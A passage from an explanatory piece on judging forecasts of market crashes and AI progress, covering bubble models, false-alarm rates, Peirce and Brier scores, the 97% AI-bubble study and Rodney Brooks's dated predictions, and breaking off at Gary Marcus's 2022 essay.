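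The record should include these misses as well as the successes. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (2009), the group's paper on two bubbles in Chinese shares, reports that the group correctly predicted the peaks in British housing in 2004, American housing in 2006, oil in July 2008 and Chinese shares on two occasions. It also reports that other predictions were less successful. LeCompte responds in *You Should Look at Didier Sornette's Work Again* that people who report their own successes tend to underreport their failures. He also objects that nobody had tested whether an investor could profit from the forecasts, and asks for results from a reasonably large sample of forecasts made in advance. The sealed rounds partly meet that request, though the group chose the assets and graded the results.

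Other critics doubt the pattern itself. In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), Bree and Joseph object that researchers fit seven adjustable numbers to very noisy prices and rarely test how good the fit is. They add that the pattern sometimes precedes a smooth decline or a further rise. Sornette and colleagues agree that a single fit is unreliable and say they therefore combine many fits over different periods. They also limit the model to crashes that grow out of a bubble, excluding those caused by outside news. Of 49 extreme price falls in an earlier study, 25 followed a bubble and 22 came from outside events. The limit is sensible, but forecasters could use it to excuse any missed crash unless someone decides beforehand how to classify crashes.

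The economist James Feigenbaum found that the swings before the crash of 1987 were detectable only if the data included the final year. Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, call it naive to remove the data closest to the end, where the pattern is strongest. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it means that forecasters may not see the signal until the end is near.

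Gustavsson and colleagues argued in *The timing of the popping* (2016) that earlier studies had shown only successful predictions, and tested the model on a selection of historical bubbles. Most of the estimated end dates were accurate, but they depended heavily on when the estimate was made. They suggest reading the date as the start of a period in which bad news can burst the bubble. This may be more realistic, but the interval score can't be calculated without a closing date.

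*Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) applies the model to a bubble that had burst four years earlier, so it has the usual weakness of a back test. In *Forecasting Bubble Bursts*, Sjögren, Levén and Gustavsson (2020) used data from one mature and two emerging markets to examine how usable the model is before a bubble bursts. They again found that the predicted end dates depended somewhat on the date of the forecast. A scorer can allow for this by fixing a schedule, such as one window on the first of every month, and averaging the interval scores of all the windows, including those issued long before the end.

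## Price run-ups and press warnings: counting false alarms

The ETH Zurich group sealed forecasts only for assets it had picked, so nobody can count the bubbles it missed or the calm markets where it correctly gave no warning. A warning rule based on a fixed signal, such as "the price has doubled in two years", makes both counts possible because a scorer can apply it to every industry and year on record, whether or not a crash followed.

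The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize for work on asset prices, doubts that such rules work. According to Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?*, he told the podcast Planet Money that year that the word "bubble" drove him nuts, and he challenged other economists to predict the next one. Fama defines a bubble as a steep rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall. To answer him, someone would have to tell beforehand which steep rises will end in crashes, not just show that many have.

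### Run-ups in American industries

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examined the returns of American industries from 1926 to 2014. It defined a run-up as an industry's shares at least doubling within two years and beating the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 crashed.

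The share that crashed rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Gain over the market in two years | Share that crashed in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

A rule that warns of a crash after every 100% run-up would therefore have been wrong 19 times in 40. Waiting for 150% makes each warning more reliable but misses crashes that follow smaller run-ups. The 53% crash rate is also imprecise. With 21 crashes in 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 68%, and the cases are not independent, because industries tend to boom and crash together, as the technology industries did around 2000.

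Fama was right that returns after a run-up were not unusually low on average, even though crashes were much more common. The industries that didn't crash often went on rising, which offset the losses. If 53% of industries lost 40% and the rest gained 45%, the average return would be about zero. Someone who sold after every run-up would have avoided many crashes without making more money. The same gap between a good forecast and good investment advice divided Sumner and his readers.

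The finance professor William Goetzmann studied the stock markets of whole countries and found that a crash was only slightly more likely than usual after a boom, according to Roberts (2017), *A Counterfactual Valuation of the Stock Index as a Predictor of Crashes*, a Bank of Canada working paper. It isn't surprising that this differs from the result for industries. An industry can double while the rest of the market stands still, but a national market rarely doubles unless the economy has changed, for example by recovering from a war or a depression.

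### Samples that contain only crashes

Greenwood later studied individual shares with Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School. Their sample has 5,306 boom-bust episodes over 43 years, far more than the earlier 40. Powell (2026) reports in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* that a share entered the sample if it had doubled within a year, cost more than five times the company's sales or book value, was still rising that month, and then lost at least half its value within 24 months. Because the last condition excludes false alarms, researchers can use the sample to study what people said before crashes, but not to estimate how often a doubling leads to one.

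At the peak, analysts forecast an average gain of 52% over the next year for these shares, against 35% for the market as a whole. Only 7% of them forecast a loss, so if such a forecast counts as a warning, the analysts caught 7% of the crashes. Fewer than 10% of press articles about these shares used words like "bubble" or "overvalued", and that share didn't rise after prices began to fall. Three months before the peak, investors were betting against these companies less than against the average company.

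Powell concludes that danger is greatest when few people are warning. The figures above can't support that, because analysts and journalists may have been just as optimistic about the shares that doubled and kept their gains. Greenwood and Stolborg found that the chance of a crash rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation higher. That raises the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, so optimism is a real but weak warning sign. If the 67% holds for every share that met the first three conditions, about 2,600 of those shares did not crash.

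People can also read the same kind of signal in opposite ways. Powell notes that American searches for "AI bubble" rose 950% in 2025, peaked in early November and had mostly disappeared by mid-January 2026. He takes the drop as a bad sign, since people had stopped worrying. The Economist looked for spikes in searches for the investments, reasoning that interest from ordinary investors peaks just before a bubble bursts. The two ideas may be compatible, because searches for "bubble" measure worry while searches for a hot investment measure enthusiasm. Testing either idea requires counting the drops or spikes that were not followed by a crash.

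### Base rates for technology booms

Two counts cover technology specifically. In "Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles" (2018), the business scholar Alina Sorescu and three colleagues found that 37 of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, or 73%, led to bubbles in the shares of the companies behind them. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (2026), Warren and Gildea look at about 200 booms that needed a large physical buildout, as railways did, taken from a study of nearly 800 technologies. They report that three in four ended in a bust, and that in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

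Both figures are near three quarters, but neither is the chance that the AI boom will crash soon. They cover a technology's whole boom, with no deadline a forecaster could use. Historians also tend to remember the innovations that attracted a lot of money, which pushes the rate up. The busts varied widely in size. The median fall was 58%, so by this count roughly three booms in eight ended in a fall at least that deep.

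The base rate for an ordinary period is far lower. Roberts estimates that at a typical moment between 1920 and 2015, the chance of a 25% fall in American shares beginning within a year was about 8%. The table shows how much the base rate depends on the choice of cases.

| Cases counted | Event | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American shares at a typical moment, 1920–2015 | A fall of 25% over a year, starting within a year | 8% |
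| Industries that beat the market by 100% in two years | A fall of 40% within two years | 53% |
| Single shares that doubled in a year and became very expensive | A fall of 50% within two years | 67% |
| Major innovations, 1825–2000 | A bubble in the shares of the companies behind them | 73% |
| Booms that needed a physical buildout | A bust, with no deadline | 75% |

A forecaster can make the outlook for AI sound alarming by quoting the bottom row or calm by quoting the top. Warren and Gildea give a reason to think AI may do better than the 75%. Earlier busts came after companies had built ahead of paying customers, but they estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. To cover the data centers already committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year.

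### Hit rate, false alarm rate and the Peirce score

The usual way to score a yes-or-no warning comes from tornado forecasting. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's weather service published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 other tornadoes. Including the correct forecasts of "no tornado", 96.6% of his forecasts were right. Critics quickly pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

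The same year the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a score that this trick can't beat. It uses two rates:

Hit rate = crashes that had a warning / all crashes

False alarm rate = calm periods that had a warning / all calm periods

Peirce score = hit rate − false alarm rate

Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 55%, and his false alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%. His Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, was 0.52. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who never warns scores 0, as does someone who always warns, because both rates are then 100%. Warning at random also scores 0 on average.

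The false alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that were preceded by a warning, is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Finley's false alarm rate was 2.6%, yet 72% of his tornado warnings were false. There were so many calm days that even a small error rate on them produced more false alarms than hits. Crashes are rare too, so most crash warnings can be false even when the false alarm rate is low.

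Suppose a crash follows 8% of periods, and a rule warns before 80% of crashes and in 20% of calm periods. In 1,000 periods, the rule warns before 64 of the 80 crashes and gives a false alarm in 184 of the 920 calm periods. A crash follows 64 of its 248 warnings, or about 26%. A crash also follows 16 of the 752 periods without a warning, or about 2%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds:

Odds of a crash after a warning = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

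The odds before the warning are 8 to 92. The warning multiplies them by 4, to 32 to 92, which is a probability of 26%. So although the rule is good, with a Peirce score of 0.6, about three in four of its warnings are false alarms.

The same warning can improve or worsen a forecaster's Brier score, depending on the probabilities they attach to it. A forecaster who says 26% after every warning and 2% otherwise averages 0.063, which is better than the 0.074 from always saying 8%. One who says 100% after every warning and 0% otherwise is wrong in 200 periods out of 1,000 and averages 0.20, which is worse than ignoring the warning and always saying 8%.

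### Choosing how easily the alarm sounds

Most rules raise an alarm when a number, such as the size of a run-up, passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more crashes but raises more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve of this trade-off, called the receiver operating characteristic. The table gives invented points on one such curve, again with an 8% base rate.

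| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Peirce score | Chance of a crash after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 0 | 8% |
| Low | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 26% |
| High | 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 41% |
| Never warn | 0% | 0% | 0 | No warnings |

The middle threshold has the best Peirce score, but it isn't the best for everyone. At an 8% base rate, the Peirce score gives one caught crash the same weight as 11.5 false alarms, because calm periods are 11.5 times as common as crashes. That weighting might suit a bank regulator. An investor who pays taxes and misses gains each time they sell might want far fewer alarms, and a pundit whose readers forget false alarms will want many more. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how bad a false alarm is for the user compared with a missed crash, and a scorer should look at the whole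 curve before calling one forecaster more skilled than another.

The area under the curve, often called the AUROC, is the chance that the rule gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen crash period than to a randomly chosen calm one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect rule scores 1.

### The Bank of Canada model

Roberts's model shows these measures at work on real prices. It compares the S&P index with a benchmark based on the previous ten years of company earnings, and converts the gap between them into the probability of a crash. In the version that covers a single month, for crashes of 25% or more,

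ln(p / (1 − p)) = −5.837 + 3.495 × gap

where p is the chance that a crash begins that month and the gap is the natural logarithm of the price divided by the benchmark. When the price equals the benchmark, p is about 0.3%. When the price is twice the benchmark, p is about 3%. The estimate peaked in December 1999 at 8.2%, which by the formula means that prices stood about 2.7 times as high as the benchmark. The average month had a probability of about 0.7%.

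The model's estimated probability that a crash would start within a year reached 71% in December 1999, compared with the average of 8%. Roberts dates the start of the crash to September 2000, so this was a hit. The estimate had reached 55% before the 1929 crash, but only 21% before the crash that began in 2007.

Nobody could have calculated that 71% in 1999, because Roberts fitted the model to data up to 2015, including the dot-com crash. To imitate a real forecaster, Roberts also ran the model using only the data available at each date. The single-month estimate then peaked at 12.7% in April 1999, 17 months before the crash began. A forecast of a crash within a year of that peak would therefore count as a false alarm. Roberts treats alarms that come too early as the main difficulty with models of this kind.

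The definition of a crash changes the results here too. The Dow fell 22.6% on a single day in October 1987, but the S&P's monthly average was only 19.9% lower in August 1988 than a year before. A warning in the summer of 1987 would therefore count as a false alarm under the 25% definition. Roberts tried four thresholds:

| Fall that counts as a crash | Area under the trade-off curve | Improvement in Brier score over always stating the average |
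|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.64 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 0.84 | 1.3% |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.4% |

The last two columns show that the model ranks months by risk well but is little help in predicting whether a crash will begin in any one of them. Its area of 0.84 means it ranked most crash months above most calm ones. But a crash begins in only about one month in 140, and even the model's highest forecast for any month was that a crash was unlikely, so its Brier score was barely better than that of a constant 0.7% forecast. Roberts reports better Brier results for the one-year version.

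These figures rest on few events. Roberts counts seven distinct crashes of 25% or more between 1920 and 2015, so a hit rate of exactly 80% isn't possible. A rule that caught six of the seven would have a hit rate of 86%, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 42%. Roberts also mentions the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Five correct warnings out of nine would be 56%, more than twice the share for the rule in the worked example.

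### 170 years of The Economist

The press provides a much longer record of warnings. The economists Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge studied *The Economist* (Roush, *Business journalists and bubbles*, 2026). They had language models read about 796,000 articles and score the roughly 468,000 that substantively discussed financial markets on several measures of speculation, including how intense each article's account of it was. According to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), the articles run from 1843 to 2013, and the economists compared the results with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s.

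The three economists also estimated that the magazine's articles implied, on average, about a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) gives the actual frequency as 5.7%. The economists call this overstatement "crying wolf". Even in the calmest month, the implied chance was no lower than 12%, about twice the actual frequency. Someone who stated 20% every six months would have an expected Brier score of 0.074, against 0.054 for someone who stated 5.7%.

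Overstating the danger by a constant amount does not change the trade-off curve, which depends only on the order of the readings. Warnings of a bubble appeared in the magazine in every month of the 170 years, so counting every warning as an alarm would give it a hit rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of 100% and a Peirce score of 0. But if the warnings were louder before crashes than at other times, a rule based on loudness could still work. Grotteria says the question is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual".

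Reports of the index's performance conflict. CFi.CN writes that it picked up the signal in 74% of bubble periods. That would be a hit rate, which is almost uninformative without the false alarm rate. Techkoll writes of 74% of comparisons, which sounds like an area under the trade-off curve of 0.74. That would already take false alarms into account and would put the index a little below Roberts's model, though the two were predicting different events.

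*研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%. That would mean no false alarms, but such a threshold is easy to find after looking at the crashes, and few episodes can have passed it. Hindsight may also have affected the language models' scores. Modern training text includes accounts of the crash of 2000, so unless the economists guarded against this, a model may score a 1999 article as more ominous than a reader would have found it at the time.

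One way to check the index is to compare it with another newspaper's coverage. *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) uses business and financial reporting in *The Times* to build a monthly index of speculation, and finds four distinct epochs. That index was designed to measure speculation, not to predict crashes. But if both indices rose before the same crashes, the signal would be less likely to come from one magazine's house style.

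### What the 97% is a probability of

The 97% is the chance that a bubble existed in September 2026, not that a crash was near, and it comes from only one of the study's three models. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the other two gave about 40%. The headline of London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), blurs the difference between a bubble and a crash. *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian put the chance of a bubble at 70% in November, which readers can also easily mistake for the chance of a crash.

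To predict when a bubble will end, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much longer such bubbles last. The table assumes a constant hazard rate and leaves out crashes that happen without a bubble.

| Average time the bubble has left | Chance that it bursts within six months, if a bubble is 97% likely | Same, if a bubble is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 16% |
| 2 years | 21% | 9% |
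| 4 years | 11% | 5% |

The assumption about duration matters as much as the choice of model. Someone who accepted the 97% figure and expected the bubble to last another four years on average would have given it about a 5% chance of bursting between October 10 and the end of 2026. The prediction market Polymarket gave a similar chance that day, 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), although the market had its own definition of "bursts".

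To score the 97%, someone must decide whether September 2026 was a bubble, and people usually decide that by looking at what prices did next. If shares fall by 80%, historians will call the episode a bubble, but if shares recover and stay high for ten years, most historians won't. Read this way, the 97% includes a forecast of an eventual crash, but with no deadline. The economists could make it scorable by stating how far prices must fall, and by when, for the month to count as a bubble.

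The researchers would also have to say which model is their forecast. If a judge ruled that there had been a bubble, the model that gave a 97% probability of one would have a log score of 0.03, and the models that gave 40% would have 0.92 (lower is better). If the judge ruled that there had not, the scores would be 3.5 and 0.51. Unless the researchers choose a model beforehand, the study will contain a good forecast whatever happens.

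## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions: scoring "no earlier than" claims

The economists who put the chance of an AI bubble at 97% gave a probability without a deadline. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did the opposite, publishing dozens of forecasts with dates but no probabilities. Brooks used to direct the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His list, *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), appeared on January 1, 2018. It covers 43 developments in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and uses three labels:

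| Label | Meaning | Number of dates |
|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") | It will not happen before that year | 36 |
| BY | It will happen by the end of that year | 10 |
| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | It will not happen before 2050, when Brooks would be 95 | 6 |

Some developments have both a "no earlier than" (NET) date and a BY date, which together make a window, but 42 of the 53 dates are only predictions that something will not happen soon. One date has no label.

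Brooks promised to review the list in public every January until 2050. He marks a date as accurate, too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he said) or too optimistic (it came later or hasn't come). He judged 16 of the 17 "no earlier than" dates that had arrived by the start of 2026 to be right, along with six of the eight "by" dates he has scored. That is a good record, but "no earlier than" claims are easier to get right.

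### What the list says about the end of a boom

The list has no item on a price crash or a funding winter. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he recalls that he almost included a date for bitcoin to fall to $200, when it cost more than $12,000, but left it out because he had no expertise in its price. He was less careful after making the list. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) forecasts, without a date, that existing cryptocurrencies will lose their remaining value.

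In a 2018 reply to a reader, Brooks predicted that the bubble of attention around deep learning would burst and that a new "poster child" would have its own hype bubble in a few years. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) similarly describes hype about one technology dying down as new hype comes along. Hype can end this way without a price crash or a funding winter, because investors can move their money from one AI topic to the next without investing any less. His reply also named something a scorer could count, which is how often applicants to top graduate schools mention the new topic and how often they mention deep learning, but the wording of his list of predictions is much looser.

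The first five items in the AI table are all about expectations for deep learning. Scoring all five avoids picking only the ones that turned out well or badly.

| Item | Date | Brooks's verdict | Independent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | True, but the deadline had passed the day before he published |
| The technical press starts reporting on those limits | BY 2018 | Right | Right, though easy |
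| Journalists at popular outlets begin writing that deep learning is finished | BY 2020 | Right | Not shown by the evidence he gave |
| Venture capitalists figure out that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Cannot be scored |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | NET right; BY depends on what "beyond" means |

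In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), Brooks thought the popular press was "still not quite at the tipping point". A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he concluded "So we are there", mainly because of an article in *The Economist* headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But an article about a technology's limits is not a claim that its era is over. Even if the press had declared the deep learning era over, the prediction would have been right only about the press, because deep learning is still the basis of the AI boom.

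Brooks graded his prediction about investors more harshly. He had written in 2018 that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly", yet in 2021 he called the prediction his first miss because many venture capitalists were already focusing on fundamentals. An outside grader would probably have left it unscored, and someone who thinks investors are still too excited about AI could just as easily call it correct.

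The "next big thing" is the most important of the five because it sounds like a forecast of what would replace the 2018 boom. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he complained that all the candidates so far came out of deep learning, and said he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else turned up. In January 2023 he thought people were converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines deep learning with older methods that use explicit symbols. By January 2024 he had settled on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and marked the item correct.

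Large language models are deep neural networks, so they don't qualify by his 2022 standard, and the prediction stays open until the end of 2027. But Brooks argued the other way in January 2023, pointing out that ChatGPT contains a lot more machinery than a plain deep network. He was also right in 2018 that papers on the next big thing already existed, since the key paper on the design of these models came out in 2017. He admits, though, that he had no idea it would be language models. Either way, the "no earlier than 2023" half of the prediction holds.

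Brooks's most direct warnings about the boom are not in his list of predictions and have no dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his January 2024 remark that there "may be yet another AI winter" just around the corner. He could have set a date for the winter, as he did for flying cars. In January 2026 he wrote that AI and robotics were at peak popular hype, but he did not say how he measured it.

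### Turning a date into a score

To score a date, we need to know how sure the forecaster was. We can more reasonably read "no earlier than 2032" (NET 2032) as giving the event a small chance of happening before 2032 than read it literally, as giving it no chance. The date is then a low quantile of the forecast. We assume that a NET date means a 10% chance that the event happens earlier and a BY date means a 90% chance that it happens by then, but Brooks never gave these numbers.

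The usual score for a quantile is the quantile loss, which statisticians also call the pinball loss. Write τ for the quantile's level (0.1 for NET, 0.9 for BY), q for the stated date and y for the date on which the event happens:

Loss = τ × (y − q) if the event comes on or after the stated date

Loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the event comes before it

Lower scores are better. For a NET date, each year the event comes before the stated date adds 0.9 to the score, and each year it comes after adds 0.1. For a BY date, each year early adds 0.1 and each year late adds 0.9.

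The score is proper for the same reason as the interval score used on the ETH Zurich forecasts. Moving a NET date one year later adds 0.9 to the loss if the event has happened by then and subtracts 0.1 if it hasn't. The two effects balance when the chance that it has happened is 10%. The losses for both ends of a window add up to the interval score, apart from a constant factor.

One of Brooks's items is a driverless taxi service in a major American city that can pick up and drop off passengers anywhere, even if only within part of the city. He said no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. But he said it didn't count because people help the cars remotely. If Waymo counts, his loss is

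0.9 × (2032 − 2024) = 7.2

If it doesn't, and the first qualifying service arrives in 2035, his loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The table adds an invented forecaster who said "no earlier than 2022".

| When the service arrives | Brooks (NET 2032) | Invented forecaster (NET 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, if Waymo counts | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 2035, if Waymo does not count | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The definition of "driverless" therefore decides which forecaster did better. Until somebody settles it, this case is right-censored at best.

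### Claims that are safe because they say little

If "no earlier than" means a 0% chance of arriving sooner, τ is zero and a late arrival adds no penalty. A forecaster could then say "no earlier than next year" about every invention and get a perfect score on all that didn't arrive within months. The 10% reading adds a small penalty for each year an invention arrives after the stated date.

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, though some readers had called him a pessimist. In his summer 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he calls the prediction solid and also "probably wildly optimistic". Both can be true, because a "no earlier than" date is right whether the event comes the next year or decades later. If electric cars reach 30% in 2040, his loss at the 10%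 level will be 1.3, even though he was right.

Some of the claims were safe because nobody was trying to make the event happen. Brooks said that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023. He was right about both, but in 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit, since no one was working on either development.

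"The AI boom will not end before 2030" is also a "no earlier than" claim, often made by people who deny that a crash is near. If it means a 10% chance of an earlier end, then at the end of 2026 it implies a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year for three years. Someone who expects a hazard rate of 15% a year gives the boom a 39% chance of ending before 2030. The claim is therefore very informative to that person, but adds almost nothing for someone who already thought a crash before 2030 was very unlikely.

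### Skill against what others expected

A forecast deserves credit for what it added to what people already believed. Comparing a Brier score with that of the base rate is one way to measure this, but the reference forecast can also be the common view at the time:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / reference forecast's loss)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse. The loss can be a Brier score, a log score or a quantile loss.

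The reference used to score a forecast has to come from the time the forecast was made. By January 2020, Brooks noticed that some of his predictions that had once seemed surprisingly slow had begun to look like "of course." Comparing them with opinion in 2020 would have given him too little credit.

Brooks kept a good record of what the self-driving car industry expected. In March 2017 he took a snapshot of a website that collected company leaders' predictions, and he has checked them every year since. Audi, for example, had expected full autonomy by 2017, and Ford thought it could bring the technology to market in 2021. His count of the predictions varies, from 21 in January 2021 to 23 a year later and 20 in 2026. At the start of 2026 he reported that the dates for 18 of the 20 predictions had passed and that none had come true, though whether every one failed depends on what counts as driverless.

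To see how skill works, suppose that someone who mostly believed the companies in 2018 gave each event in the table below an 80% chance, and that we treat Brooks's NET dates as 10% forecasts. The table also gives the Brier scores.

| Event | Outcome | Brooks (10%) | Industry believer (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities before 2025 | No; Waymo was in three | 0.01 | 0.64 |
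| Pickup and drop-off anywhere in part of one major city before 2032, if Waymo counts | Yes | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| The same, if Waymo does not count and nobody else manages it in time | No | 0.01 | 0.64 |

If Waymo doesn't count, Brooks's skill over the two events is 98%. If it does, his skill is −21%, because his average Brier score is 0.41 and the believer's is 0.34. One badly missed date can outweigh a good one because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

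Company executives' forecasts are also easy to beat, since the executives had cars and shares to sell. On the 10-city item, Brooks's skill is 89% against someone who gave a 30% chance and zero against someone who, like him, gave 10%. Most of his credit on self-driving cars therefore depends on how many informed people in 2018 shared his doubts. A survey of engineers without a stake in the companies would have been a better reference than corporate promises.

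### Grading his own predictions

Brooks has been more open about his record than most forecasters. He publishes his misses, and in January 2021 he refused to let others blame Covid for missed dates, because his predictions are about unexpected delays. But he wrote the predictions, chose the categories and judged the results himself.

In January 2025 Brooks added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened much sooner than he predicted but are not what people had expected (Brooks, 2025). His main example is the Waymo service. *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) already required that no human be driving the taxi, "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent the condition about remote operation to save this prediction. But Waymo's remote staff don't steer. They send the cars advice, such as to go around a stopped truck, and he reported that this happens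 every mile or two. A grader could reasonably decide either way whether that counts as operating a car.

Brooks has two other reasons to say the service falls short. His 2018 list required viable businesses rather than demonstrations, and Waymo still doesn't always drop passengers where they ask. In August 2026 he described a ride that ended away from his house even after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support.

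His summer 2026 review makes the Waymo verdict harder to defend. In it he closed seven predictions early, including one that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. For this prediction he also counted services with remote operators, and argued that Waymo could not grow from about ten cities in 2026 to 50 in 2027. The prediction looks safe even on this looser definition. But if Waymo's service counts toward the 50 cities, it is hard to see why it doesn't count as a service in one city. An outside grader would apply the same definition to both predictions, and might well mark the 2032 date as too pessimistic.

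Closing predictions early also biases the score toward successes. A "no earlier than 2028" prediction can fail on any day before 2028 but can't be confirmed until the end of 2027, so a forecaster who closes it early records a success while it could still fail. The risk is small in this case, but a scorer could instead leave the item open and note that it has, say, a 99% chance of being right.

Two of the other early closings concern space tourism, and Brooks introduces both as correct:

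- **Suborbital flights more than once a week, NET 2022 and BY 2026.** The only two companies in the business had paused their flights, so the "by" date will fail. Brooks admits later in the same section that he was too optimistic.
- **Regular orbital flights with paying customers, NET 2027.** Brooks says this has not happened because most recent passengers were government astronauts, not tourists. But the item said "paying customer" and did not mention tourists. At least one paid flight went up every year from 2021 to 2025, so an outside grader could call that regular and mark the prediction as too pessimistic.

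Predictions can also change when a list is copied. Brooks's original list and his scorecards up to January 2021 dated the first driverless taxi service "no earlier than 2022", but every table since January 2022 gives 2021. Brooks wrote in 2026 that he had never altered those columns, so this is probably a copying mistake. It doesn't affect his verdict, because he judged that no such service existed by the end of 2021. But a service that started during 2021 would have made the original prediction wrong and the miscopied one right. Readers can check the date in the original post, which is still online.

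### The ten-year prediction about language models

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the ten years up to January 1, 2036. In the one on large language models, he predicts that models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects developers to surround the models with "lots of mechanism" to keep them boxed in, and competition to center on those mechanisms.

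This prediction has a deadline but can't be scored as written. Brooks doesn't specify how many products must explain their outputs, how much mechanism counts as "lots", or what would show that the explanations were key. He gives no probability, and he is again the judge. In his first review, in January 2026, he already cites advertisements on San Francisco buses and links in answers from Google's Gemini as signs that the prediction is coming true. A link to a web page can support an answer without showing which training data produced it, so a strict grader might not accept the links.

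It also isn't a forecast that the boom will end, because language models could meet both conditions during a price crash or miss both while investment keeps growing. Another of the five, which is easier to check, is that no clear winner will have emerged by 2036 among new designs that go well beyond today's artificial neurons. This amounts to "no earlier than 2036" for a successor to current neural networks.

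A version of the language-model prediction that others could score might be "There is an 80% chance that on January 1, 2036, at least five of the ten most-used chatbots will, when asked, identify the training documents that most influenced an answer, as judged by a named panel." Brooks might not accept that wording, but he could substitute his own numbers.

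## Claims that AI progress was stalling: scoring conditional forecasts

Unlike Brooks, people who say AI progress is stalling seldom give dates, but many attach a condition, such as "if developers only make the models larger". A scorer then has to check whether the condition held as well as whether progress slowed. Claims of a stall drew wide attention in March 2022, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, in November 2024, when journalists reported shrinking gains from larger models, and in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users.

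The condition is usually about pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs, such as correct answers to maths problems. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, get much more reinforcement learning and work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast about larger pretraining runs therefore covers only one source of progress.

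### Marcus's essay and his bets

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 10, 2022), Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and perhaps a point of "diminishing returns". Scaling meant training larger models on more data. As evidence, he cited research on models larger than GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, in which extra size had begun to help less with toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date or probability.

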